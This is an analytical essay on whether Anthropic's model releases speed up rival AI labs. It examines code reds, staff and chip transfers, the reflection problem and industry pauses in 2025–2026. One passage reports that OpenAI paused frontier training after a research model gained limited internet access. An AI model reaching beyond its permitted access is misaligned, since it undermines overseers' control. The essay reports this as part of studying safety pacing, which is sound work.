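### When OpenAI finished GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI must have completed the model before the code red, because customers such as Notion and Box had been testing it for "several weeks". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had worked on the model for many months, and that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came out that week.

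The Verge's sources gave a different account of the date. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* reports that, according to them, OpenAI had planned to launch the model later in December but competitive pressure led it to aim for 9 December instead. If they were right, OpenAI gained at most 20 days. On either account, OpenAI already had the model, so the code red may have changed when GPT-5.2 launched but can't have caused its development.

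Any acceleration should instead appear in later models. OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January with a second large release, and it launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, 66 days after the memo. Extra staff or chips could have brought the launch forward in that time, but an outsider would need the original schedule to tell whether they did.

### Catching up with Claude in 2026

In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would focus on coding and business customers. Simo told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI couldn't afford to be distracted by "side quests", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. In the quoted remarks, she named Anthropic but no particular release. Quartz attributed Anthropic's position largely to Claude Code and Cowork, which had gained customers over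 time.

OpenAI announced the closure of its Sora app on 24 March. Axios reported that the Sora researchers would continue to work on simulating the physical world, for use in robotics, so they did not move to coding models. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, OpenAI reportedly diverted Sora's chips to running Spud, a new model for coding and business products. But OpenAI had already completed Spud's initial development when it announced the closure. Using more chips to run a finished model can't make it arrive sooner, though it may leave more computing power for training the next one.

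Companies competing for users can also take chips away from research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted that the company had taken computing power from researchers so that ChatGPT users could generate images. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present", Inc. reported.

Google made a change closer to frontier research. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google DeepMind had formed a "strike team" to improve its coding models, and its sources linked the team to pressure from Anthropic's recent releases, according to Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in a memo that "we must urgently bridge the gap" in models' ability to act as agents, though the passage Sherwood News quotes doesn't name Anthropic. The Information reported that Google later made the team permanent and asked it to change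 how the company trained its models. If that change worked, it could speed up the development of many later models.

By August, Google had nevertheless delayed its next flagship model by two months because internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding, The Business Times reported. Several leading researchers, including a co-lead of Gemini, had left for competing labs, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Nolan (2026) also reported that staff were exhausted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

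Google may have delayed the launch in response to its rivals. A model that would have led the market in spring might have looked weak after the new releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, giving Google a reason to hold it back and improve it. A rival's release can therefore delay a launch while increasing research effort. Someone looking only at launch dates would conclude that Google had slowed down.

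Meta, too, tried to close the gap in coding by turning its own engineers into trainers for its models, as Li (2026) reported in August in *Meta turns its engineers into trainers in coding race*. Those engineers were also using Claude. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* describes Meta and Microsoft as among Anthropic's largest corporate customers. A new Claude model could therefore speed up Meta's work by giving its engineers a better tool, even without competitive pressure or staff reassignment. If Meta produced more after a Claude release, researchers would have to separate the effect of the tool from that of the rivalry.

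### Why leaked memos mislead

Reporters hear about dramatic reorganisations, such as a "code red" after a rival's release, far more often than routine ones, because they make better stories. Suppose, hypothetically, that labs reorganise teams 40 times a year and that a rival's release prompts ten of those changes. If journalists learn of eight of those ten but only three of the other 30, rivals would appear to explain eight of the 11 known cases, or 73 percent, when the true share is 25 percent.

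Managers also tailor their explanations to the audience. Altman's memo was meant to motivate staff, so it may exaggerate Google's influence. Executives speaking to reporters would rather present a launch as long planned, so Simo's comments on GPT-5.2 may understate that influence.

### Systematic data on staff and chips

Researchers could avoid relying on leaks by using records that cover every lab, whether or not it had a crisis. Four sources are available in principle:

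| Source | What researchers could learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Which skills a lab wants to hire, and when | They omit internal transfers, and one advert may fill many posts |
| Employment histories from professional networking sites | Moves between labs, usually to the month | People update profiles late, and vague job titles hide their projects |
| Authors' affiliations on papers | Who works where, and on what topic | Papers appear long after the work, and labs keep much of it secret |
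| Reported computing budgets | How much a lab spends on research | Figures are mostly annual and combine many projects |

Annual budgets are too coarse to reveal a code red. If a lab used 20 percent more computing power for research during eight weeks and then returned to normal, its annual total would rise by only 3 percent, which would be hard to notice because labs' budgets grow so quickly.

Headcounts also omit the growing part of the work that AI agents do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, counting only agents that staff used interactively. A lab can now increase its effort on a model by running more agents, and the increase would not appear in job postings or employment histories.

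### A comparison with a control group

With good enough data, researchers could compare a team before and after a rival's release and subtract the change in a team that the release didn't affect:

effect = (change in exposed team) − (change in comparison team)

Suppose a lab's model team grows 15 percent in the three months after the release, from 400 people to 460, while a comparison team grows 10 percent, from 300 to 330. The estimated effect is 5 percentage points, which is 20 people in a team of 400, and the other 40 would have joined anyway.

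A suitable comparison team is hard to find because every frontier lab hears about a major release. Another team in the same lab is also unsuitable if it supplies the extra people. If 30 people move from the comparison team to the model team, the estimated difference is 60, even though the model team gained only 30. AI groups in another field, such as drug discovery, might be a better choice because they hire similar people and use similar chips but don't sell chatbots. Researchers would need to check that these groups and the model team had grown at similar rates before the release.

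Researchers would also need monthly figures for the staff and chips on each project, starting well before the release, and the date on which managers first heard about the rival's model. They would need to study more than one release, because another event in the same month could have caused the change. They would have to choose the releases in advance and measure from the release, or from the first warning of it, rather than from the code red. Labs declare code reds when things are going badly, and the quarter after an unusually bad one is often better even if the lab changes nothing.

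Most of these records exist only inside the labs, which could share them in confidence with an outside auditor. Without such access, researchers can apply the method only to crude measures such as job postings.

### From transfers to research speed

Even if a release clearly caused a lab to move staff, the lab's research won't speed up in proportion. Take an invented lab of 1,000 people, half of whom work on models. After a rival's release it moves another 100, or 10 percent of its staff, from products to models for eight weeks. Suppose research output follows

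output = people^0.4 × chips^0.6

The model team is 20 percent larger, but its output rises by only 7.6 percent (1.2^0.4 ≈ 1.076) because the newcomers share the same chips and each additional person adds less than the one before.

The newcomers also need time to learn. Suppose they contribute nothing for four weeks and each takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time. The team then loses the equivalent of 25 people, and its output falls by 2 percent during those weeks. The table shows how much ordinary progress the lab gains over the eight weeks.

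| What the lab moves | Output once everyone is trained | Progress gained in eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, who need six weeks to learn | +7.6% | 0.2 days |
| 100 people, who need four weeks to learn | +7.6% | 1.5 days |
| 20 percent more chips, usable at once | +11.6% | 6.5 days |
| The same chips and 100 people, who need four weeks | +20% | 8.2 days |

The exponents are assumptions, and a team with idle chips would benefit more from extra people. But a short code red can easily achieve very little. If the newcomers needed more than about six weeks to learn the work, the lab would have made less progress after eight weeks than if it had not moved them. Adding chips involves no such learning period, so news that a lab has moved computing power to its next model is stronger evidence of acceleration than news that it has moved people.

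The example also assumes that the 100 people had been working on products, which is often unclear in practice. Quartz noted that OpenAI's Sora group belonged to its research division. The agents that Altman postponed were both a research area and a product. The technology analyst Benedict Evans regarded OpenAI's abandoned side projects as experiments in finding something more durable than a model that competitors could match (Evans (2026)).

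Suppose the 100 people had come instead from a team of 200 working on the model after next. With the same chips, that team's output would fall by 24 percent, and eight weeks at that rate would set its model back by almost two weeks. The lab's next model would arrive a day and a half earlier.

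## Attributing a response to one lab

Suppose leaked records show that a rival moved researchers and chips to its next model soon after Anthropic released one. To conclude that Anthropic accelerated the rival, one has to accept five premises:

1. The rival acted after the release.
2. It would not have acted then without the release.
3. The action advanced its capability.
4. The advance lasted.
5. No other lab's release would have prompted the same action.

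The conclusion can be unlikely even when each of the five premises is likely. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 33 percent sure that all five are true. Some premises are also matters of degree. If another lab would have prompted the same action a month later, Anthropic accelerated the rival by up to a month.

Most disputes are about whether the rival would have acted anyway for its own reasons, and whether another lab would have taken Anthropic's place.

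### Timing, capability and duration

Launch dates and dated memos show whether a rival acted after a release. But a rival that heard about the model early may have responded before the release, so researchers should measure its response from the date the first credible rumour reached it, if they can find that date.

Researchers can judge whether the action advanced capability by looking for transfers of people or chips to model training, followed by better scores in the areas the rival wanted to improve. A record of what the transferred staff did is the best evidence that the rival did more than change the release date of a finished model. Google's coding "strike team" meets this standard better than OpenAI's code red, because Google asked the team to change how the company trained its models, while most of the code red concerned ChatGPT's speed and features.

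The rival's later models show whether an advance lasted. If a lab finished one model early by taking staff from the next, the gain soon disappears. Other changes, such as Google's merger of its two research groups, are hard to reverse. Labs that are ahead tend to stay ahead. Zhang and colleagues found that differences in developers' positions were about as large six months later, but that may only be because the labs with the most money and the best researchers keep those advantages.

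### Whether the rival would have acted anyway

The useful signals are the rival's earlier plans, its usual schedule, and what its decision-makers said about the decision. These signals can conflict. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cites three sources who said Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three days after the report.

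This looks like a response to OpenAI, but Opus 5.5 came out about two months after the previous Opus model, which is the usual interval. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to launch something impressive. If Opus 5.5 was the model the sources had in mind, OpenAI may have influenced the decision without changing the date by more than a few days.

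The most serious objection is that a common cause led both labs to launch. In the simplest case, both labs receive new chips in the same quarter, and whichever launches second seems to be reacting to the first.

Published methods can also make labs appear to be responding to each other. Suppose a university group publishes a cheaper way to train models in March, and three labs launch models that use it in June, July and August. The last two labs would seem to be responding to the first, although all three were responding to the paper. When a lab publishes a method along with its own model, as DeepSeek did with R1, it does influence the labs that use the method. But if two of those labs later launch in the same week, that doesn't show that they influenced each other.

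A newer common cause is AI that helps build AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If other labs' models help their researchers in the same way, several labs will speed up together even if none of them is responding to the others.

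The best evidence against all these alternative explanations is a document from the time of the decision that names the rival. In one memo, Google told an AI team to work on a response to ChatGPT, and neither chips nor a research paper can explain that instruction. Such a memo shows why the team changed its task, but not that the team's previous work would have advanced AI more slowly.

### The reflection problem

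Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model leaderboard Arena, told Reuters that after every Anthropic release the safe bet was that OpenAI would soon follow, and vice versa (*Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, Daily Sabah, June 2026). His remark would be equally true whether the companies were reacting to each other or to the same outside events.

Economists call this the reflection problem. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing about optics or people couldn't tell, however long they watched, whether the image moved the person, the person moved the image, or something else moved both.

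Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, sets out a model in which a person's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of a group and on the person's own circumstances. A simplified version for AI labs is

change in a lab's pace = direct effect + β × average change across all labs

The direct effect is what new chips, say, would do for a lab that ignored its rivals. β measures how strongly labs respond to each other, from 0 for no response to just under 1. If the chips help every lab equally, the average change works out as

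average change = direct effect ÷ (1 − β)

Now suppose five labs get new chips in the same month, and all of them then work 20 percent faster. Any row of this table would explain it:

| Direct effect of the chips | β | Total change in pace |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.75 | 20% |

In the first row the labs ignore each other, and in the last row rivalry produces three quarters of the speed-up. All three rows predict the same 20 percent, so more precise data on the labs' pace would not help outsiders tell them apart.

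A change that reaches only some labs would help. Suppose only one of the five labs gets the chips, which directly speed it up by 10 percent. If β is 0.5, that lab speeds up by 12 percent in total and each of the other four by 2 percent, for an average of 4 percent. The four labs have no new chips, so their 2 percent must be a reaction. Dividing it by the average of 4 percent gives the correct β of 0.5. If β were 0, the four labs would not have changed.

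Differences of this kind exist, but few rule out a direct effect on the other labs. Google trains its models mainly on chips of its own design, while several rivals depend more on Nvidia's. If a delay at Nvidia slowed those rivals and Google then also slowed, that would suggest Google had been responding to them. But both kinds of chip depend on some of the same manufacturers, so a shortage at those manufacturers could slow all the labs directly.

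Researchers also need to know which labs watch each other. Manski shows that researchers who don't know how people form their groups can't infer this from behaviour alone, and can't even establish that group influence exists. If OpenAI pays attention mainly to Google and Anthropic, an average over ten labs would mismeasure the pressure on it.

The encyclopedia entry *Reflection Problem* mentions another solution, which requires knowing how long the group takes to influence its members. If labs always needed two months to react, researchers could separate a reaction from a common cause that affected every lab at once. But a lab can cut a price within hours and move staff within days, while training a model takes months, and the lab may start any of these before the rival's launch.

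Manski lists three sources of evidence on group influence: controlled experiments, people's own explanations, and records of what they did. Researchers cannot randomly assign frontier releases to labs, and launch records are subject to the reflection problem. That leaves explanations from people inside the labs, though these are often biased.

Those explanations suggest that influence runs in both directions. Three people told Reuters that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, redirected researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. If a later Claude model put pressure on OpenAI, part of that pressure came from OpenAI's own earlier work.

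### Whether another lab would have prompted it

Even if a rival clearly responded to an Anthropic launch, it might have responded to another lab's launch soon afterwards if Anthropic had not launched. Zhang and colleagues counted 30 frontier versions over 116 weeks, eight of them from Anthropic. The average gap between launches was therefore 3.9 weeks (116 ÷ 30), and without Anthropic's eight it would have been 5.3 weeks (116 ÷ 22). As a rough estimate, a rival that responds to any frontier launch would have waited about 1.4 weeks longer on average.

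That average combines two very different situations. In 22 of the 30 cases, the next launch came from another lab, so removing Anthropic changes nothing. In the other eight, the rival has to wait for the next launch by someone else, which takes about 5.3 weeks if launches come at random times. Averaged over all 30 cases, the added wait is about 1.4 weeks.

Launch timing isn't random, which probably makes Anthropic easier to replace as the trigger for a competitor's response. The median gap between a rival's launch and Anthropic's next frontier version was a week, so a lab that responds to every frontier launch would often have had a reason to act before Anthropic did.

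The effect of removing one lab depends heavily on how many labs are competing. Zhang and colleagues derive a rule for labs that release at the same rate and take turns. With N labs, a new model arrives N times as often as any one lab releases, so removing one lab multiplies the average gap between releases by N ÷ (N − 1). With two labs the gap doubles, and with six it grows by only 20 percent. The number of labs above 50 points on the Artificial Analysis index rose from two to six in the summer of 2026, so within about six weeks a leading lab became much easier to replace.

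A missing lab's customers would also move to other suppliers. In the demand model of Zhang and colleagues, one of three equal leading labs would keep about an eighth of its share a year after it stopped releasing models. If one of its two competitors disappeared and that competitor's customers spread across the remaining suppliers in proportion to their size, the lab that had stopped would keep about a sixth, and the rate at which it lost share would fall by only 14 percent. This calculation assumes that the remaining competitor would improve just as fast without the missing lab, which is part of what critics and defenders disagree about.

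How much a delay matters depends on the type of response. A company needs only one good reason to merge two research groups, so without Anthropic's launch it might merge them five weeks later, after another lab's launch. But each launch can set off a new temporary push. If every push gained a rival a day and a half, the rival would lose 12 days of progress over the 116 weeks if there were eight fewer launches.

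Every lab can use the replacement argument, which makes it a poor defence of the industry as a whole. If one of six equal labs left, the gap between launches would grow by 20 percent. If five of them left, the gap would be six times as long. Each lab can truthfully say that leaving would change little, even if competition among the labs greatly accelerates AI.

### Labs without a close substitute

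The 1.4-week estimate assumes that rivals care equally about every frontier launch, but they may care much more about launches from a competitor that is taking their customers. Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic earned the most revenue of any developer on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks, with a share between a third and two thirds.

The table shows how the estimate depends on which launches a rival responds to. The last two rows use partly invented numbers. The middle row is based on the assumption that the rival made eight of the 30 versions, and the last row on the assumption that eight versions took the overall lead, five of them Anthropic's.

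| Launches the rival responds to | Average gap | Gap without Anthropic | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier launch | 3.9 weeks | 5.3 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| Any frontier launch by another lab | 5.3 weeks | 8.3 weeks | 3.0 weeks |
| Only launches that take the lead | 14.5 weeks | 38.7 weeks | 24.2 weeks |

The last row overstates the effect. Without Anthropic, some models that came second would have come first, and rivals would have responded to those. A better measure is how long the next lab needed to produce an equally good model.

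In September 2026, how far a rival's response could be attributed to one lab depended on the kind of work. GPT-6 Astra overtook Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall index two days after Fable 5.1 came out, so a rival worried about general capability would have faced the same pressure almost as soon without Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 kept a lead equal to about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate.

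A lead in programming also puts more pressure on rivals than a lead elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a capability advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share of programming use by about 20, and its share of most other kinds of use by five to nine.

A lab that opens a new product category may be even harder to replace. Its launch shows competitors that customers will pay for something that no existing test measures. Without that lab, competitors' responses would be delayed until another company tried the same idea, which might take a month or several years.

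### ChatGPT and the rumour about Anthropic

In November 2023 The Atlantic reported that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out partly because it believed Anthropic was preparing a chatbot. The article, by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, drew on interviews with ten current and former OpenAI employees, according to Tech Policy Press.

The later Reuters report cites four people who said that some OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November.

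This is unusually good evidence that a rival changed a lab's plans, because it comes from people inside the company and includes a rough alternative date, three to four months after the actual launch. But that date, March, was under discussion and perhaps not a firm plan. Competition also wasn't the only motive. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* quotes an account in which Altman wanted to see how ordinary people would use the company's AI.

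The story doesn't support the claim that Anthropic's releases accelerate its rivals, because Anthropic hadn't released anything. It had trained a first version of Claude earlier in 2022 but kept it from the public while it did safety research. OpenAI was responding to a rumour about an unreleased product. Anyone who blames Anthropic for ChatGPT's early launch therefore has to blame it for building a chatbot or letting the news get out. A study of launch dates would show OpenAI leading and Anthropic following a few months later.

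OpenAI also can't have made much progress in basic capability in two weeks. Its staff had been working on an assistant and a chat interface for some time, and they rushed to turn existing technology into a product. The effects on capability came later, when ChatGPT's success led Google to declare its own code red and, later still, perhaps to merge its research groups.

If OpenAI would otherwise have launched in March, Anthropic brought these later events forward by about three to four months at most. Google might not have needed prompting, since Pichai thought it would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway. If OpenAI had waited and launched its chatbot with the stronger GPT-4, the outcome is harder to judge, because Google might have started later and then worked faster.

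### Coding agents after Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Programmers use it from the command line, where a model reads and edits their files and runs programs for them. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June.

The order of release suggests that OpenAI and Google imitated Claude Code, and the similar form of the three tools supports this. A large company could also build a command-line tool in two months, but not the model inside it, so OpenAI and Google must have begun much of the underlying work before they saw Claude Code.

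A common cause could also explain part of the sequence. Reasoning models had spread to several labs by early 2025, and a model that can work through a long problem is better suited to writing software on its own. Anthropic's coding agent also came after an earlier one, Devin, which the start-up Cognition announced in March 2024.

Evidence that Anthropic affected its rivals' research is stronger for the following year. According to Daily Sabah, OpenAI moved more resources into Codex after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code in late 2025. Google's strike team and Simo's "wake-up call" to OpenAI's staff followed in the spring of 2026. In these cases, people at or close to the rival companies mentioned Anthropic by name, and at least one of the changes concerned how a rival trained its models.

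By then the labs' announcements had also begun to resemble each other. Tech Brew (2026) noted that OpenAI presented GPT-5.3-Codex in February as a model that had practically coded itself, weeks after Anthropic made a similar boast about its Cowork tool. OpenAI may have copied the boast, but it's at least as likely that both companies were using AI to write much of their software and wanted to say so.

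The argument that another company would have had the same effect is less convincing here than for an average frontier launch. Cognition and other start-ups might eventually have shown how much customers would pay for coding agents, but they often bought their models from the frontier labs, so their success brought those labs revenue, while Anthropic's took revenue from OpenAI and Google. But the pressure on those two labs built up over many months as Anthropic gained customers, so it is easier to attribute to Anthropic as a company than to any one of its releases.

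### Anthropic's reasons for staying at the frontier

In October 2026 Amodei answered criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, in a post on X, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted with commentary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He wrote that the forces behind this are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

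Amodei cited actions Anthropic had taken at a commercial cost as evidence that the strategy works. The company had supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety, when regulation was unpopular, and had put strong safeguards against biological misuse on its models. Mowshowitz agreed that such actions had cost the company a lot.

Calvin listed evidence for the opposite conclusion, including Anthropic's team to design its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". He also objected that Anthropic's revised safety policy had dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

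Amodei replied that the chips, computing deals and research spending were ordinary business that predated his call for the industry to slow down. He defended the revised policy as necessary for flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic can be the best of the existing labs and still fall short of what the situation requires, and he considers its very good models a mixed blessing.

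Much of Calvin's criticism doesn't depend on how rivals respond. Anthropic is a frontier lab, so if it develops AI twice as fast as it did a year ago, AI advances faster even if no other company reacts. The five premises matter only for the further charge that Anthropic makes other labs go faster too.

Anthropic's defenders cannot easily answer that charge by arguing that rivals take little notice of its models, since the race to the top works only if those rivals pay close attention to Anthropic and change their behaviour in response. Critics have the opposite problem if they say that Anthropic's models spur its rivals but its safety practices have no effect on them.

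Each position can be made internally consistent. A defender can say that several labs would have released an equally capable model within weeks, but none would have been the first to adopt the same safeguards. A critic can say that a company copies a rival's product because it is losing customers, but seldom loses customers because its safeguards are weaker.

The defence is strongest if rivals are already developing AI as fast as they can, because Anthropic's example can then improve their safety practices without speeding them up. The shortage of computing power in 2026 only partly supports that premise. OpenAI reportedly freed chips for its coding products by closing Sora, which suggests that even a lab short of computing power can shift it to areas where a rival is ahead.

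## Pauses, withheld models and structural models as stronger tests

Leaked memos and interviews can't settle what a rival would have done if Anthropic had not released a model. Researchers could run a stronger test by finding a case where a lab delayed or withheld a model for reasons unrelated to its rivals, then checking whether those rivals slowed down. Economists call such a case a natural experiment, because chance or an outside decision takes the place of random assignment.

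Amodei himself accepts part of the critics' claim. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but did not say by how much. A good natural experiment would supply a figure:

response = (days by which the rival slips) ÷ (days by which the lab slips)

If Lab A reaches a capability 40 days late and this makes Lab B reach it 10 days late, the response is 0.25. A response of zero means B ignores A, and a negative response means B sped up to exploit the opening.

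The estimate is reliable only if the delay is long enough to matter to rivals, its timing is unrelated to their own progress, and its cause affects them only through the delay. Labs held back models or training on at least four occasions in 2026.

| Event | Dates in 2026 | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | April to June | General sale | Access for selected organisations |
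| OpenAI's first pause | August | Parts of the work on Astra | The rest of that work |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Launches of other models |
| Anthropic's training delay | November to January at the earliest | Pretraining of its next model | Other research and development |

### Models that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had held back a model once before. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes Amodei explaining that the company didn't release the first Claude in 2022 because it feared starting an arms race. He thought that "probably the world gained a few months". The gain can't have been longer than the time between Claude being ready and ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic also made the decision because of how it expected rivals to react, so the second condition fails.

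Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear.

Rivals kept launching models in April, including Muse Spark, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4, but they must have done most of the work on them before learning of the restriction. Google formed its coding strike team that month, reportedly because of Anthropic's recent releases, which may or may not have included Mythos.

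Mythos was also an unusually capable model, which is why Anthropic restricted it. A rival might have slowed down because it wasn't losing customers to Mythos, or sped up because it was alarmed by what Mythos could do. Anthropic may have lacked the chips to offer such a large model to everyone, and a shortage would have constrained its rivals too.

The restriction could still have helped to separate competitive pressure from learning. In April rivals knew that the model existed, but their customers could not switch to it. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. If rivals moved staff and chips in April, they were probably reacting to the news that such a model was possible, whereas lost sales would more likely explain a move after 9 June. But US export controls came into force three days after the launch, and Anthropic withdrew the model until the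 end of the month.

To use what remains of this test, researchers would need weekly records of the staff and chips that each rival devoted to coding and cybersecurity from March to July. They would also need to know when each rival first heard about Mythos.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. According to a second Axios report that month, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, the company announced on 18 August that it would pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

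OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause can't have delayed the model by more than a few weeks. Anthropic, Google and Meta had all launched models in the two days before, but those launches are little evidence of how fast the three labs were doing research in August.

A lab that pauses because its model behaves dangerously has often just made a large advance. Rivals then see both a stronger competitor and a temporary halt, which could push them in opposite directions. The danger might also lead other labs to pause independently. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had promised in a blog post to explain how it would contribute to coordinated pacing, a deliberate slowdown across the industry. If Anthropic was already changing its plans for the same reasons as OpenAI, we can't infer from its behaviour how a lab responds to OpenAI's pause.

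*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives OpenAI's own account of the second pause. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During those 11 days it launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. Judged by its launches, OpenAI would have seemed to be working unusually fast while its frontier training was stopped.

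During the pause, Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. Like OpenAI's launches, these provide little evidence about the developer's training.

If a rival had slowed down that autumn, researchers could not easily have told whether the pause was responsible, because several other events happened in the same month. Eight days before the pause, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The same day, in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. OpenAI's response to Anthropic is well documented and was in the direction of caution, but it concerned oversight, not the speed of research. On 29 September,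 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls.

They also could not have seen the slowdown in public data. At 14 points a year, 11 days of progress adds 0.4 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, while new records normally vary by about three points either side of the trend.

Internal data would be much more precise. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a graph of OpenAI's pretraining loss over time, published by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. If the pause delayed OpenAI's progress, an updated graph should show the loss falling later than the earlier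 trend implied. Similar graphs from rivals would show whether they slowed too.

Pachocki warned that this measure is hard to compare across labs and leaves out advances made after pretraining. The first problem matters little here, because researchers can compare each lab with its own past. The second is more serious, because the reinforcement learning that OpenAI partly paused in August comes after pretraining.

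### Anthropic's training delay

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage of Amodei's November essay announcing that Anthropic had postponed pretraining from November to January, by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay if Anthropic had not made enough progress by January.

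This is a better candidate than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic planned the delay and its timing was not prompted by an alarming incident. The date may still depend on rivals' progress. Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's index earlier in November, and a lab that is ahead can wait with less risk of losing ground.

The theory of such pauses also makes the result hard to interpret. In the equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model where the leader pauses, the firm behind keeps developing at full speed until it catches up, and only then may both pause. If OpenAI and Google kept working at the same speed during Anthropic's delay, they could be following this equilibrium or simply be indifferent to Anthropic. At intermediate levels of risk, the model also has an equilibrium in which both firms always race. The same delay could therefore have different effects depending on what the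 firms expect of each other, so the result of one episode might not apply to the next.

OpenAI's first visible response came the same day, when it echoed the call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on safety standards and limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A change in OpenAI's own training would take weeks or months to show.

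Anthropic also made several other changes at about the same time. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) reports that the company had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, in a record offering. A rival might speed up because Anthropic could now buy more chips, and this could hide any slowdown caused by the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to safety-related projects. Those transfers might slow its capability research more than the delay does.

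The most useful evidence would be each rival's planned start date for its next training run, recorded before 30 November, and the actual start date. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would be well placed to collect both.

### Why six weeks may amount to three days

Delaying one stage of training does not delay everything a lab does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

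The main assumption is that research and development continue in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods with the help of existing models, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Suppose the next model would make research 6 percent faster than the current one. Going without it for 42 days would then delay progress by roughly 2.5 days (42 × 0.06). If a dangerous capability could come only from that training run, it would be delayed by the full six weeks.

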